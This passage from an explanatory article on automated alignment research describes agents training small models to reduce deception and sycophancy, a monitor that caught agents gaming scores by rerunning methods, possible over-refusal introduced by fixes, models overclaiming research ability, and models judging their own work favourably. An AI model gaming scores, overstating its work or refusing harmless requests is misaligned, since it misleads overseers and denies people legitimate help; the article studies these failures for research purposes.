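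A public standard lets outsiders compare a model's behaviour with what the developer intended. But it can't determine how a model will interpret a principle in an unfamiliar case, and if the same model writes and ranks the responses, one misreading can affect both the writing and the ranking. Evidence of the procedure's effects would have to come from measurements of models trained with and without the self-written data, not from a description of the procedure.

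### Automated researchers that fix other models

An AI agent can also design the whole correction, including the data, the training objective and how to combine them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty. Training a model with each proposed method took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

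For each safety benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

An improvement from 0.60 to 0.80 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw.

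Of the 1,601 methods, 74% used the target model's own outputs in training. Among the methods for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. These self-authored targets worked, and the methods to keep were selected using outside benchmarks.

The high share is partly due to the rules, which barred the agents from using a stronger model's outputs. Chen and colleagues also restricted the objective or the data in one run, and found that the objective mattered more. This is some evidence that who wrote the data is not the main cause of success or failure, although one run is not enough to be sure.

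In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents' best method closes 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the 28 people could submit ideas but not revise them after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. The held-out results are better evidence that the methods work.

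The fixes may also have made the models worse in ways the check missed. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but the check usually rejected a method only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. The check also didn't test for over-refusal, which the researchers began measuring in later runs on larger models, so some of the improvement on harmful requests could have come from refusing more requests in general, including harmless ones.

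A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three for its problem, and none was the final choice. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, also reports occasional cheating. It found that the agents often misunderstood the purpose of the score they were trying to raise.

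Public benchmarks give these agents an outside check that much safety research lacks. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. One reason is that the agents' errors are correlated, because they "share weights, training processes and data". Five independent reviewers who each miss a flaw 20% of the time will all miss it only about once in 3,000 cases, but five copies with the same blind spot could all miss it in one case out of five.

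### Models as judges of proposed fixes

When no benchmark can show which fix is better, a developer may ask a model to choose. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with experience in the field scored proposals, discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept only pairs on which a researcher was strongly confident and saw a clear difference in quality.

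The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other human experts. A developer who used a judge with 60% accuracy to choose between two fixes would end up with the worse one in two cases out of five.

The human standard is uncertain. Before discussion, researchers agreed with colleagues outside their discussion pair only 53% of the time, and each spent about ten minutes on average on a proposal, including discussion. With 92 pairs, the models' scores have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The result is good evidence that models don't yet match expert judgement on this task, though it only weakly indicates which model is best.

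Baig and colleagues identified two sources of error. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how closely a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A developer could reduce these errors by showing each pair in both orders and leaving out information that the judge tends to overuse.

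TASTE can't measure whether models favour their own work, because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals. There is some evidence that models overrate their own work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI agents could discover a training technique as good as one in a recent human-written paper that the agents had never seen. Their best efforts achieved 15% of that technique's gains. According to the article's subtitle, AI can't yet automate such research, "but it will claim otherwise". *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

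A model that favoured its own work would be a poor judge in a correction pipeline. Given a choice between its own draft and a person's verified answer, it might keep the draft, mistakes included. It might prefer the familiar style, or it might be judging the draft by the same mistaken standards it used to write it. To separate these explanations, a third party could rewrite both answers in the same style without changing their content. If the model no longer preferred its own answer, style would be the more likely cause. If it still did, mistaken standards would be more likely, and hiding the author's name wouldn't solve the problem.

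Training an automated judge on human ratings can improve it. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) collected ratings of AI-generated research ideas from 6,749 scientists and found that automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on those ratings did up to 27% better than leading models and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. A judge of forgetting and refusals could similarly be trained on replies that people had marked as leaks, safe answers or needless refusals, with some replies kept back to test it.
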